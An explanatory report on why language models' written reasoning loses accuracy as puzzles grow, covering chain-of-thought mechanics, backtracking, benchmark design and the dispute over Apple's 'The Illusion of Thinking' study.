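# Why reasoning in words gets worse as problems grow: iteration and backtracking in language models

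## What it means to work through a problem in words

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Since about 2024, developers have trained some of these programs to write out intermediate steps before they answer, with notable success. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions an OpenAI model that solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt in May 2026. Yet these models solve small puzzles, grids, lists and logic exercises more reliably than large ones with the same rules. A person who can add four numbers can usually add forty, given paper and patience. There are several competing explanations for why the same isn't true of a program that writes its steps down, and they all depend on how the program writes.

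### Tokens, attention and the context window

A model reads and writes in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that one token is about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 entries, according to Barolo's introduction *From Tokens To Agents* (2026).

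A language model generates text in a loop. It processes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop stops when the model produces a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The software usually picks tokens with some randomness, because always taking the most likely one tends to produce dull, repetitive text. The model can therefore solve a puzzle on one run and fail the same puzzle on the next, so its accuracy has to be measured as a rate over many attempts.

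The model has no separate store for intermediate results, so what it wrote three thousand tokens ago can influence the next token only through attention, the operation by which each position in the text draws on earlier positions. As Barolo describes it, the model computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query (what would be relevant here), a key (what the token contains) and a value (the content it passes on). Multiplying one token's query by another's key gives a score, and the scores determine how much of each value goes into the first token's updated representation. The model runs many of these operations in parallel and repeats them across dozens of layers. If a text contains "total 9" in one place and "total 14" in another, and the model has to write a sum next, the right total must get the higher score. Only the surrounding words and the positions of the two phrases indicate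 which total that is.

The model can draw on a limited amount of text, known as the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for its Claude models, compares it to a "working memory". The window has to hold the response as well as the question. Anthropic's current models have windows of a million tokens, roughly 750,000 words, and can write up to 128,000 tokens in reply to one request. Most test puzzles take up a tiny part of that.

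### Chains of thought and the models trained to write them

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. Researchers call the full text of one such chain a reasoning trace.

A language model produces each token with one pass through the same stack of layers, so a model that answers at once can do little computation on a hard question. Writing out steps helps because it adds more passes, and each later pass can use the intermediate results already written. Theorists have proved versions of this claim. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) describes the gain as extra computational steps plus persistent state, but cautions that the trace uses up context, may be wrong, and may not affect later computation. Traces are therefore imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer, because the computation that produced the answer can differ from the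 written steps.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant training method, which goes back to DeepSeek-R1. The model first learns to imitate worked examples. It then attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and reinforcement learning makes successful kinds of output more likely. The resulting chains of thought contain more exploration and checking than those of ordinary language models.

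OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens for how much a reasoning model writes per problem. Developers can adjust this reasoning effort through a setting that runs, depending on the model, from "none" to "xhigh". OpenAI shows its customers a summary of the trace and keeps the raw text private, so much of the close reading of traces is of models that anyone can download.

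### A text that only grows

Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, write the generation loop as a formula. If π is the model's rule for choosing the next token, then one step turns a text of n tokens into

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = (x₁, …, xₙ, π(x₁, …, xₙ)).

Each step adds one token and leaves the existing text unchanged, so a text of n tokens has n + k tokens after k steps. Yang and colleagues contrast this "write-once nature" of chain of thought with a Turing machine, an idealised theoretical computer that can overwrite its tape. Ordinary software also discards a subtask's working data once the subtask is finished.

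*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) concludes from this that the model itself cannot roll back an early error, which may then spread through everything that follows. The model indeed cannot delete what it has written, but it can write "that was wrong, the total is 9 again", and attention can in principle favour the correction over the mistake. The mistake stays in the context, so every later step has to discount it. How well models do that has to be tested by experiment, because the formula does not determine it.

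The restriction applies within a single trace. Between turns in a long conversation, the surrounding software can edit the earlier text. Anthropic, for example, offers a service that replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary.

### A worked example: four numbers and a total of fifteen

Suppose we want to choose numbers from the list 9, 7, 5, 3 that add up to 15. One systematic method is to go through the list in order, take each number, and undo the latest choice whenever the total goes too high or the list runs out. Programming courses teach this as backtracking, which Stanford University's *Backtracking 1* (2025) sums up as "choose, explore, unchoose". Working through this example in words takes thirteen lines.

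| Line | Text | Kind | State the line needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take 9. Total 9. | iteration | target 15; total 0; first number is 9 |
| 2 | Take 7. Total 16, too high. | iteration | total 9; next number is 7 |
| 3 | Undo 7. Total back to 9. | backtracking | total before the 7; 9 still chosen |
| 4 | Take 5. Total 14. | iteration | total 9; next number after 7 is 5 |
| 5 | Take 3. Total 17, too high. | iteration | total 14; next number is 3 |
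| 6 | Undo 3. Total back to 14. List finished. | backtracking | total before the 3; 9 and 5 still chosen; 3 was the last number |
| 7 | Undo 5. Total back to 9. | backtracking | total before the 5; 9 still chosen |
| 8 | Take 3. Total 12, too low. List finished. | iteration | total 9; next number after 5 is 3; nothing follows it |
| 9 | Undo 3. Total back to 9. | backtracking | total before the 3; 9 still chosen; no options left after 9 |
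| 10 | Undo 9. Total back to 0. | backtracking | total before the 9; nothing chosen |
| 11 | Take 7. Total 7. | iteration | total 0; next number after 9 is 7 |
| 12 | Take 5. Total 12. | iteration | total 7; next number is 5 |
| 13 | Take 3. Total 15. Done. | iteration | total 12; next number is 3; target 15 |

Eight of the lines are iteration, repeating one operation (add the next number, compare with 15) on one item after another. The other five are backtracking, and each has to abandon a choice, restore the situation from before that choice, and direct the search to an option not yet tried.

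The arithmetic is trivial, but keeping track of the state is harder. When line 7 undoes the 5, the most recent total on the page is 14, but the correct one is 9, which appears further up. Lines 6 and 9 both begin "Undo 3", but line 6 goes back to 14 and line 9 goes back to 9. The total 12 also appears twice. On line 8 it is a dead end because the list has run out, while on line 12 it is one step from the answer.

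A conventional program handles this easily because it stores the state of every open decision in a structure called the call stack. Stanford University's *Recursive Backtracking* explains that the program returns to the previous decision point, undoes the decision there and tries the other option. A chain of thought has no equivalent, so the model must reconstruct the earlier situation from the text. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that no dedicated validator or rollback mechanism governs the move from one written step to the next.

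This also complicates counting backtracks in real traces. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) uses another language model to count the places where a trace abandons a line of reasoning and returns to a previous step. That count would include a line that read "Undo 5. Total back to 14", even though the line restores the wrong total. The number of backtracks in a trace is therefore weak evidence by itself of how many of them worked.

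### Three kinds of size

The example has an input size of four because the list has four numbers. Its solution length is three, since a correct answer needs three additions in order. Its search size is sixteen, because each number is either in or out, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 subsets. The trace tests only eight of them. Line 2 rules out three more, since the sum of any subset that contains both 9 and 7 is already too high. The search starts from the empty subset and stops before it reaches the remaining four.

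Search size is therefore an upper limit, and the order of the list can determine how close a search comes to it. If the numbers are rearranged as 7, 5, 3, 9, the same method finishes in three lines with nothing to undo, though all three sizes are unchanged. With a target of 13, the search cannot stop early because no subset reaches it. *Solving problems recursively*, a set of programming notes from Aalto University, gives a count of 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 calls for a program that searches through every subset of n numbers without finding a solution, which is 31 calls for four numbers.

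The three sizes grow at very different rates. A list of twenty numbers is five times as long as a list of four, but it has 1,048,576 subsets, which is 65,536 times as many. More generally, *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact* (2025) ties the worst case of a tree search to the number of options at each decision and the greatest depth of the tree. Choosing a subset of twenty numbers takes twenty decisions, each with two options, to include a number or leave it out. If each step had only one option, the solution would be just as deep but would require no search.

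Now suppose that a model does well with four numbers and badly with twenty. It had more entries to read, probably more additions to get right, and vastly more subsets it might have to try. Any of these could have lowered its score, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Many studies have this problem because they vary only one measure of difficulty. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) defines one complexity parameter, and raising it increases the state space, the solution length or the interactions between constraints. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, each extra disk adds one item to the input and roughly doubles the length of the solution, so 8 disks take 255 moves and 10 take 1,023. Someone who knows the standard method can solve either without searching.

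Better designs hold at least one factor constant. *LongReasonArena* (2025) has one task that lengthens a list in which the model must find two entries with a given sum. Another task keeps a board of letters fixed and lengthens the word the model must find on it. The word task keeps input size almost constant, but a longer word still increases solution length and possible search together. *CogniLoad* (2025) independently varies a logic puzzle's length, intrinsic difficulty and share of distracting statements. *seqBench* (Ramezanali, 2025) separates the number of actions, the number of "backtracking steps" and the proportion of irrelevant facts. However, "backtracking" has a different meaning in *seqBench*, where going back for a key after meeting a locked door is part of the correct route and so belongs to solution length.

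*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) shows how hard it is to separate the effects of proof length and input length. Models had to say whether a given statement followed from a program written in Prolog, a programming language made of facts and rules. The researchers gave every rule-defined term exactly one rule, so that no proof required backtracking, and lengthened the chain of rules from 0 to 22. Because each program contained only material that the proof used, longer proofs came with longer programs, from a median of 133 tokens up to 62,000. The correlation between proof length and program length was 0.97, too high for a regression to separate their effects reliably. The researchers then built a second version, with 50 programs and questions of six different depths about each one, 600 questions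 in all. Deep and shallow questions about the same program came with the same text, so input length could not explain a difference in accuracy between them.

### The candidate explanations

Separating the sizes narrows the field without settling the cause, since a single slip can fit several accounts. If line 7 of the example had restored the total to 14, that would be a wrong step, a failure to find the right number in earlier text, and a faulty backtrack, all at once. Researchers have proposed six main explanations for the decline:

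- The test itself may be flawed, for instance because some of its larger problems have no solution or need an answer longer than the output limit.
- Small errors may add up, so that even a high step accuracy leaves little chance of getting through hundreds of steps without a mistake.
- The model may lose track of a long input, and skip, repeat or misread entries that it would handle correctly in a short list.
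- Backtracking in written text may cost too many tokens, or may go wrong when the model has to restore an earlier state from a page full of abandoned ones.
- The trace may fall into a loop, in which the model repeats attempts that have already failed and never reaches the untried ones.
- The model may write too few steps, and stop short of what *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) calls the "required reasoning depth", the minimum number of written steps that lead to a solution.

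## How accuracy falls as problems grow

All six explanations must account for the same fall in accuracy, but the shape of the curve can help distinguish them. If small errors add up, accuracy should fall steadily as solutions get longer. If large answers exceed the output limit, accuracy should hold up and then drop to zero at one size. A drop at the same size in every generation of models would point to a limit of reasoning by adding one token after another. If the drop moves to larger problems in newer models, better training is evidently helping, though there may still be a limit at a larger size.

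### Logic grids with a countable number of answers

In a logic grid puzzle, N houses stand in a row and each has M attributes, such as the occupant's name, drink and hobby. Every attribute has N values, one for each house, and the solver uses clues to work out which value belongs to which house. There are N! ways to distribute one attribute over the houses (N × (N − 1) × … × 1), so the grid has (N!)ᴹ possible fillings. Three houses with four attributes allow 1,296 fillings. Four houses with three attributes allow 13,824, and six houses with six attributes allow about 1.4 × 10¹⁷.

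*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) generated 1,000 of these puzzles, 40 for each of the 25 grid sizes from 2 × 2 to 6 × 6. Every puzzle has exactly one solution, and a model got credit only if it filled every cell correctly. The table gives the percentage of puzzles each model solved, by number of possible fillings. Only the first three are reasoning models.

| Model | Under 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ or more |
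|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 98.1 | 88.2 | 59.5 | 17.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These scores are from February 2025 and are now out of date, but the pattern is still useful. The reasoning models' scores fall gradually, even though each column has roughly a thousand or more times as many possible fillings as the one before. The o1 scores are somewhat inflated because Lin and colleagues ran it three times and kept the best result. The ordinary models' scores drop much earlier. A bigger model helped mainly on small puzzles. Increasing Llama's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from 8 billion to 405 billion doubled the score in the first column but barely changed the last two.

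Larger grids also give a model more chances to fail, because one wrong cell spoils the whole answer and a 6 × 6 grid has 36 cells, compared with four in a 2 × 2 grid. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 36.2% of all the puzzles but filled in 54.3% of the cells correctly. Lin and colleagues therefore added a second measure of difficulty. They ran Z3, a conventional solver program, 32 times on each puzzle and counted its conflicts, the contradictions that force it to backtrack. A puzzle with no conflicts can usually be solved by straightforward deduction, however many ways there are to fill its grid. Accuracy also fell as conflicts increased, and most models struggled above about 20.

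Work from the second half of 2026 shows the same trend in newer models, though in less detail. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) further trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, on logic puzzles with feedback from a solver. The model then solved 91.5% of the small puzzles, but its accuracy still fell clearly as the puzzles grew. Phi-3.5, a model of about the same size without reasoning training, had solved 19.4% of the small puzzles in *ZebraLogic*, though the two sets of puzzles may not be identical. On the largest puzzles, the newer model also made fewer new deductions per attempt, even though it needed more.

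*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models, including GPT-5.2, on matching markets, where the solver pairs up two groups according to their members' preferences, as when a city assigns pupils to schools. The difference in accuracy between small and somewhat larger markets was statistically significant in 32 of 53 comparisons. Significant differences appeared for models that could solve at least some of the small markets, since a model that fails those has no room to get worse.

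### Long chains that need no backtracking

Accuracy also falls on problems that require no backtracking. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, gave models a list of random equalities between variables, such as a = b and b = c, and asked whether two of the variables were equal. A conventional program can solve this in one pass through the list, merging groups of equal variables as it goes. The researchers raised the number of variables from 2 to 144 and varied the probability that the list directly equated any two of them. They asked ten yes-or-no questions about each list and, for each number of variables, took the highest error rate across all probabilities.

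At 144 variables, DeepSeek-V3.2's worst error rate was over 90% with its reasoning mode off and about 1% with it on. GPT-5-mini, another reasoning model, also stayed at about 1%. The error rate of the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 began to rise slightly at 34 variables and reached 3.4%. Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers class as a non-reasoning model, reached about 22%, so error rates vary widely among non-reasoning models.

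Random guessing on yes-or-no questions would give an error rate of 50%, so it can't explain V3.2's 90%. V3.2 was wrong 4.4% of the time when the list directly equated the two variables, about 58% when the connection ran through one other variable, and about 85% when it ran through two. We would expect this pattern from a model that looks for a direct statement and answers "no" if it finds none.

The reasoning model R1 did worst on much shorter lists of equalities than V3.2 did. V3.2's errors peaked near a probability of ln n/(n − 1) for n variables, where the equalities first link all the variables together. R1's errors peaked closer to 1/n, where there are fewer equalities and the chains between variables are longest on average. For 144 variables, these probabilities give roughly 360 and 72 equalities, respectively. The length of the chain therefore affected R1's accuracy more than the length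 of the list.

R1's error rate rose almost twentyfold, from about 0.04% for chains of three links to 0.78% for chains of seven. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as errors multiplying along the chain, but if every link carried the same small risk, the rate would have little more than doubled. Either the later links are harder than the earlier ones, or long chains add some other difficulty. I would not rely on the exact figures, because a rate of 0.04% is only four mistakes in ten thousand questions.

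Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, tried to make tasks more tedious without making them harder to understand. They generated 20 problems for each setting. In one task, the model picks which of four sets of true-or-false values makes a logical formula true. With 16 propositions, o1 scored 100% on formulas nested four levels deep, 73% at eight levels and 35% at twelve, where guessing gives 25%. R1 also fell from 100% to 35%. Accuracy fell gradually with depth, but each added level can double the formula's length, so a formula twelve levels deep can be 256 times as long as one with four.

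Counting words is a very simple form of iteration. o1 counted up to six different words in ordinary paragraphs almost perfectly, while the other models were already becoming less accurate. When the researchers raised the minimum paragraph length about thirteenfold, o1's accuracy fell below 40% for three or more words. In a travel-planning task, which involves search, o1 solved every problem with ten cities and five required visits, and 75% of those with twenty cities and eight visits. R1's success rate fell from 90% to 5% between the same two settings. Scores on both tasks are generous because a problem counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Each setting had only 20 problems, so differences of ten percentage points mean little.

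Some low scores probably have nothing to do with reasoning. In another task from Malek and colleagues, models had to choose the correct negation of a formula. When the formulas used single letters, R1 scored 15% at four levels of nesting, 17% at eight and 82% at twelve. Because R1 did so much better on the larger problems, its errors on the smaller ones most likely had another cause, such as the answer format. *When Reasoning Collapses* (Ikramullah, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 90% of four-step logic questions correctly when it gave only the answer, and 0% when it could write out its reasoning first. Two other models in that study scored 0% on the logic questions at every depth. A fault in the scoring is a more plausible explanation for these results than a collapse of reasoning.

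### A cliff in graph problems

Accuracy collapses most clearly on problems about graphs, which are networks of points (nodes) joined by one-way links (edges). The model gets a list of edges and has to give a path from one node to another. Path length is a poor measure of difficulty, because even a long path takes no search if it has no forks.

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, use a measure called lookahead, the number of rounds of search a solver needs to identify the right first step. In each round, the solver follows all open paths one edge further. Suppose the edges are 2→3, 4→1, 3→6, 5→4 and 5→3, and the task is to get from 5 to 6. After one round, the solver has reached 4 and 3 and can't yet choose between them. After the second, it has reached 1 and 6, which shows that the right first step is to 3, so the lookahead is two.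 The number of branches is the number of edges leading out of the starting node, which is also two here.

This measure exposed a weakness in NLGraph, an established benchmark. On its hard part, whose graphs have 26 or more nodes, o3-mini gave a correct path 99% of the time and R1 did so 96% of the time. But those graphs have so many edges that the expected lookahead is below two, so finding a path takes almost no search.

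Rameshkumar and colleagues then built 2,220 problems with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and with 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches, ten for each combination. Accuracy dropped abruptly to zero for all the models, for most of them at a lookahead of about 100 to 200, and sooner with more branches. The researchers could afford to run the full o3 model only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, where it scored 10% with two branches and 0% with more than two. Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a similar drop to near zero on its puzzles, at a different puzzle size for each model.

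They also restated the graphs as logic exercises ("if someone is a cat, they are a mammal") and asked only for the next step of the proof. The sharp drop in accuracy came earlier, at a lookahead of about 16 to 32. Scores then levelled off at around 50% with two branches and 25% with four, the same as random guessing. A score of 50% can therefore mean that the model is no longer solving the problem at all.

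A larger lookahead needs a larger graph, because the graph must contain a wrong path about as long as the right one. Solution length, input size and the amount of search therefore grow together. To remove the search, Rameshkumar and colleagues tested plain chains of up to 1,536 links, with no branches. The models did much better than with two branches, but their accuracy still fell quickly at large depths. When the researchers listed the links in path order, every model was close to perfect. I think this is the most informative control in the study, because the chain and the answer were as long as before and only finding the next link in the list had become easier.

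The researchers read 20 traces in which R1 wrongly concluded that no path existed, all with lookaheads of 300 or more. In 15 of them, R1 had missed an edge that it needed and that the text had already stated, and in five it had missed one of the edges leading out of the start. After the mistake, it continued correctly down the wrong branch. In 16 of 20 traces where R1 gave a wrong path instead of no path, it had included an edge that wasn't in the graph.

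The reasoning models rarely hit their output limits in these tests, and they tended to write less as the lookahead grew. Lin and colleagues found a milder effect in the logic grids. Up to 20 solver conflicts, o1-preview wrote about 400 tokens per conflict, but its total output stopped growing above 30 conflicts.

How much this drop in accuracy matters depends on how often hard problems occur. In one large knowledge graph, 99% of node pairs have a lookahead of 100 or less. Hard problems are more common in written mathematics. Rameshkumar and colleagues use the number of lines in a proof as a rough equivalent of lookahead, and half the proofs in the NaturalProofs collection have 16 lines or more. When they inserted an error into such proofs and asked models to find it, accuracy again dropped sharply for the longer ones.

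### Sharp falls and coarse scales

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026) covers the widest range of puzzles. It tests six models on nine puzzles, each with up to six levels of difficulty, and uses a program to check every answer. Higher levels have, for example, more disks in the Tower of Hanoi, more clauses in a logical formula or more random turns to scramble a Rubik's Cube.

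Averaged across models and puzzles, success fell most between levels three and four. But the level at which each model began to fail varied between puzzles, so a model's threshold on one puzzle is a poor guide to its threshold on another. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of all its tests and solved logical formulas up to level six, whereas most models failed these from level three onward. Yet it failed the Tower of Hanoi at level four, which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved. DeepSeek-V3.2 was also the only model to solve the Rubik's Cube at level six, but it failed early on several other puzzles. Almost every model failed Sudoku at every level.

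The study describes these falls as abrupt, like a phase transition, but I don't think its design can establish that. It defines the collapse threshold as the level at which accuracy falls fastest, and even a gently declining curve has such a point. It also records each result as a pass, a fail or a "collapse", meaning the model gave no complete or readable answer. If a model's record on a puzzle is one pass or fail per level, it can only go from success to failure in a single jump.

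The choice of scale can also make a gradual decline look like a sudden collapse. If a model's accuracy halved with every hundred moves in the Tower of Hanoi, it would fall smoothly as the number of moves grew. A plot of the same model's accuracy against the number of disks would show about 65% with six disks, 41% with seven, 17% with eight and 3% with nine. Someone who saw only this second plot might well conclude that reasoning breaks down at eight disks, though nothing in particular happens there.

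The evidence of a collapse is better for the graph problems, because lookahead grows in proportion to path length instead of doubling, and the scores stay at zero over many settings. The collapse is real, but the data don't show how narrow a range it happens over. Each setting has only ten problems, so a model that could solve a quarter of them would still score zero about once in eighteen tries.

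Difficulty can also rise while the problems stay short. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models on writing, checking and repairing logical proofs of a few pages at most. A program checks each proof and finds the first real mistake. On a basic proof-writing task, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%. On a harder one, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini scored 6%. No model solved the hardest tasks in the set.

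Arkoudas and Batzoglou object to tests that rely on sheer size. They argue that failure on an enormous Tower of Hanoi is unsurprising and mostly reflects bookkeeping errors. That objection is fair if the aim is to measure ingenuity, but this report is trying to explain those errors. Their own results suggest that bookkeeping matters in short proofs too, since models often write a proof containing a faulty inference that they reject when they see it by itself.

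### Thresholds that move

The size at which accuracy drops differs between related models. In the graph problems of Rameshkumar and colleagues, R1, a version of DeepSeek-V3 with added reasoning training, stayed accurate up to larger lookaheads than V3 did. In the logic grids, o1-preview and the later o1 scored about the same on the smallest puzzles, at 98% and 97%, but o1 scored 42.5% on the largest, up from 17% for o1-preview. All of the improvement was on larger puzzles, so a test made of small puzzles would have missed it.

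Newer models are not always more reliable. Among the six models in the April 2026 puzzle study, Kimi K2 Thinking was the least reliable and gave no usable answer in nearly half its tests, although it is much newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Where the number of possibilities grows very quickly with puzzle size, a large gain in ability may appear as only a small increase in the size of puzzle a model can solve. A logic grid with six houses and six attributes is one step larger than a grid with five of each, but it has more than five million times as many possible fillings.

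It is harder to say whether the threshold can keep moving. Huang, Nickell and colleagues tested this in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (October 2026), using small models that had to name the next step of a proof without writing any reasoning. They started with short lookaheads and raised the maximum by eight whenever the model got 98% right. Qwen3-0.6B trained this way reached 98% accuracy on lookaheads up to 256. The same model got stuck at about 45% when it was trained on the full range of difficulties from the start, which is no better than choosing between two branches at random.

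The order of the training problems alone can decide whether a model masters a given size. But progress slowed as training went on. Mastering lookaheads up to 128 took about 82,000 units of computation, and going up to 256 took 259,000, more than three times as much. Huang and colleagues fitted a curve to such runs that levels off at a maximum lookahead, which they estimate at 51 for a model with 410 million parameters, 82 for one with 1.4 billion and 235 for one with 2.8 billion. This suggests that each model has a limit, which is higher for larger models. The limit applies to what a model can work out before it writes anything. A model that writes out its reasoning can compensate by trying a branch and backtracking, provided it has enough tokens and returns to the right place.

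## Failures produced by the test, and the dispute over Apple's puzzle study

A model can get a low score because the test is faulty. In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by researchers at Apple, started a public argument over how much this explains the decline on large problems. The paper reported that the reasoning models of the time failed completely once a puzzle passed a certain size. Critics replied that some of the puzzles had no solution and that others needed answers too long for the models to print. The critics were right about some of the largest puzzles, and in November 2025 Apple's researchers published a revised version without those puzzles. The revised results still showed the collapse, because it had begun at sizes smaller than those removed.

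### Four puzzles of adjustable size

The researchers turned to puzzles because they distrusted the usual mathematics tests. Models scored lower on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better in 2025. The 2024 problems may have been in the models' training data. The researchers could also make each of the four puzzles slightly larger by increasing its size, n, which they could not do with a competition problem.

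One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers face each other in a row with one empty space between them. They must swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a single checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks, moving only the top block of a stack.

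| Puzzle | What n counts | Moves in the shortest solution | Where the models collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | disks | 2ⁿ − 1 | about 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | checkers of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 | about 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | actor-agent pairs | roughly proportional to n | mostly 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | blocks | roughly proportional to n | by 30 blocks |

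The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. The conference version of *The Illusion of Thinking*, published at NeurIPS 2025, adds the pair QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers also ran o3-mini, but couldn't read its traces. They gave each model 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program replayed the moves in each answer and marked the whole answer wrong if any move was illegal.

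Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, object that the study reports averages without confidence intervals. The omission matters less where accuracy collapses to zero than at intermediate puzzle sizes, where models succeed some of the time. Zero successes in 25 attempts is good evidence that the success rate is below about 11%. But if two models succeed about half the time, their success rates must differ by nearly 30 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant with 25 attempts each.

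### What the models did as the puzzles grew

On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well as the thinking models or better, and used fewer tokens. The thinking models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Both kinds fell to zero as the puzzles grew, though the thinking models did so at larger sizes. The researchers found the same pattern when they gave both models in each pair the same total number of tokens and checked whether any attempt succeeded.

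The thinking models wrote more as the puzzles grew, up to roughly the size at which their accuracy collapsed. On larger puzzles they wrote less, although they were mostly well below the 64,000-token cap. This drop in length was steepest for o3-mini and mildest for Claude. Apple's researchers interpret it as a sign of a fundamental limit on how reasoning scales, but their critics dispute this.

The prompt required the models to write out a full list of moves for every solution they considered, so the researchers could extract each attempt from Claude's traces and check it. With towers of one to four disks, attempts late in the trace tended to be less accurate than early ones. With five to seven disks, later attempts were slightly more accurate, and with eight or more, hardly any attempts were right anywhere in the trace. The researchers conclude that the model "overthinks" easy puzzles, finding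 the answer early and then exploring wrong ones.

Their method probably exaggerates this. When the same list of moves appeared several times in a trace, they kept only its first appearance. In one published trace, for a tower of two disks, Claude finds the three-move solution at once and then repeats it six times. Under that rule, the trace contributes one correct attempt, near the start. Two of the repetitions concern an apparent misprint in the puzzle. The goal, as quoted in the trace, leaves out the second disk, and Claude rechecks its answer while trying to interpret the instructions.

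In one run, Apple's researchers put a solution method into the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out, but performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers single this out as their most notable result. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes Iman Mirzadeh, one of the study's two lead authors, as telling him that supplying the algorithm was "not helping their performance at all".

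For the Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence that the difficulty lies in carrying out the moves, since the method leaves nothing to search for. The models probably knew the method already, which would explain why they gained nothing from reading it. The Checker Jumping run, which the researchers added in reply to critics, is weaker evidence, because a model following the procedure in that prompt would still have to do all the searching, trying each possible move and backtracking when it got stuck.

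### Answers too long to print

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025) argued that the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi happens simply because, beyond a certain puzzle size, the full list of moves no longer fits in the model's output. Opus is Anthropic's model Claude Opus, which wrote part of the text. Alex Lawsen worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

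The first version of their comment assumed that a model has to print the full sequence of moves again at every step, which would take about 5 × (2ⁿ − 1)² tokens. From this they calculated a limit of seven or eight disks, which is where the models failed. But Apple's prompt asks for one complete list in the final answer, so the length grows with the number of moves, not its square. The formula also doesn't support the comment's own figures, because it allows only six disks in 64,000 tokens. The models in Apple's study solved towers needing about a hundred moves, or seven disks, more than half the time. A second version of the comment corrected the arithmetic, which put the limit at about 12 or 13 disks, and concedes that the models fail well before that.

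Khan and colleagues get a similar limit by counting about eight tokens per move, including brackets and commas. The table applies their figure to several puzzle sizes and also gives the Apple researchers' findings on the first wrong move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one full list | Share of 64,000 | First wrong move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,040 | 3% | around move 40 to 50 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 8,184 | 13% | around move 100 |
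| 12 | 4,095 | 32,760 | 51% | sometimes before move 50 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 65,528 | 102% | |
| 15 | 32,767 | 262,136 | 410% | |

The objection is therefore sound for 13 or more disks, and Apple's researchers removed those sizes from the revised version. It may also hold for 12 disks, because a model that obeyed the prompt would write the full list of moves once while thinking and again in its answer, using more than 64,000 tokens.

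Khan and colleagues wrongly claim that a limit near 13 disks matches the reported failures. The models failed at about eight disks, where the list of moves takes up only 3% of the budget. Marcus's *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* makes the same point about eight disks, though it grants that Apple's researchers should have dealt with the length of the largest answers.

The position of the first wrong move is even stronger evidence against a length limit as the cause. The models typically made an illegal move about a tenth of the way through the ten-disk puzzle, after some 800 tokens of the answer, whereas a length limit would have left each list correct up to the point where it broke off. Longer reasoning didn't reliably postpone the mistake. Thinking models got further on average, but at sizes where both models of a pair scored zero, the one without thinking sometimes went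 longer before its first error.

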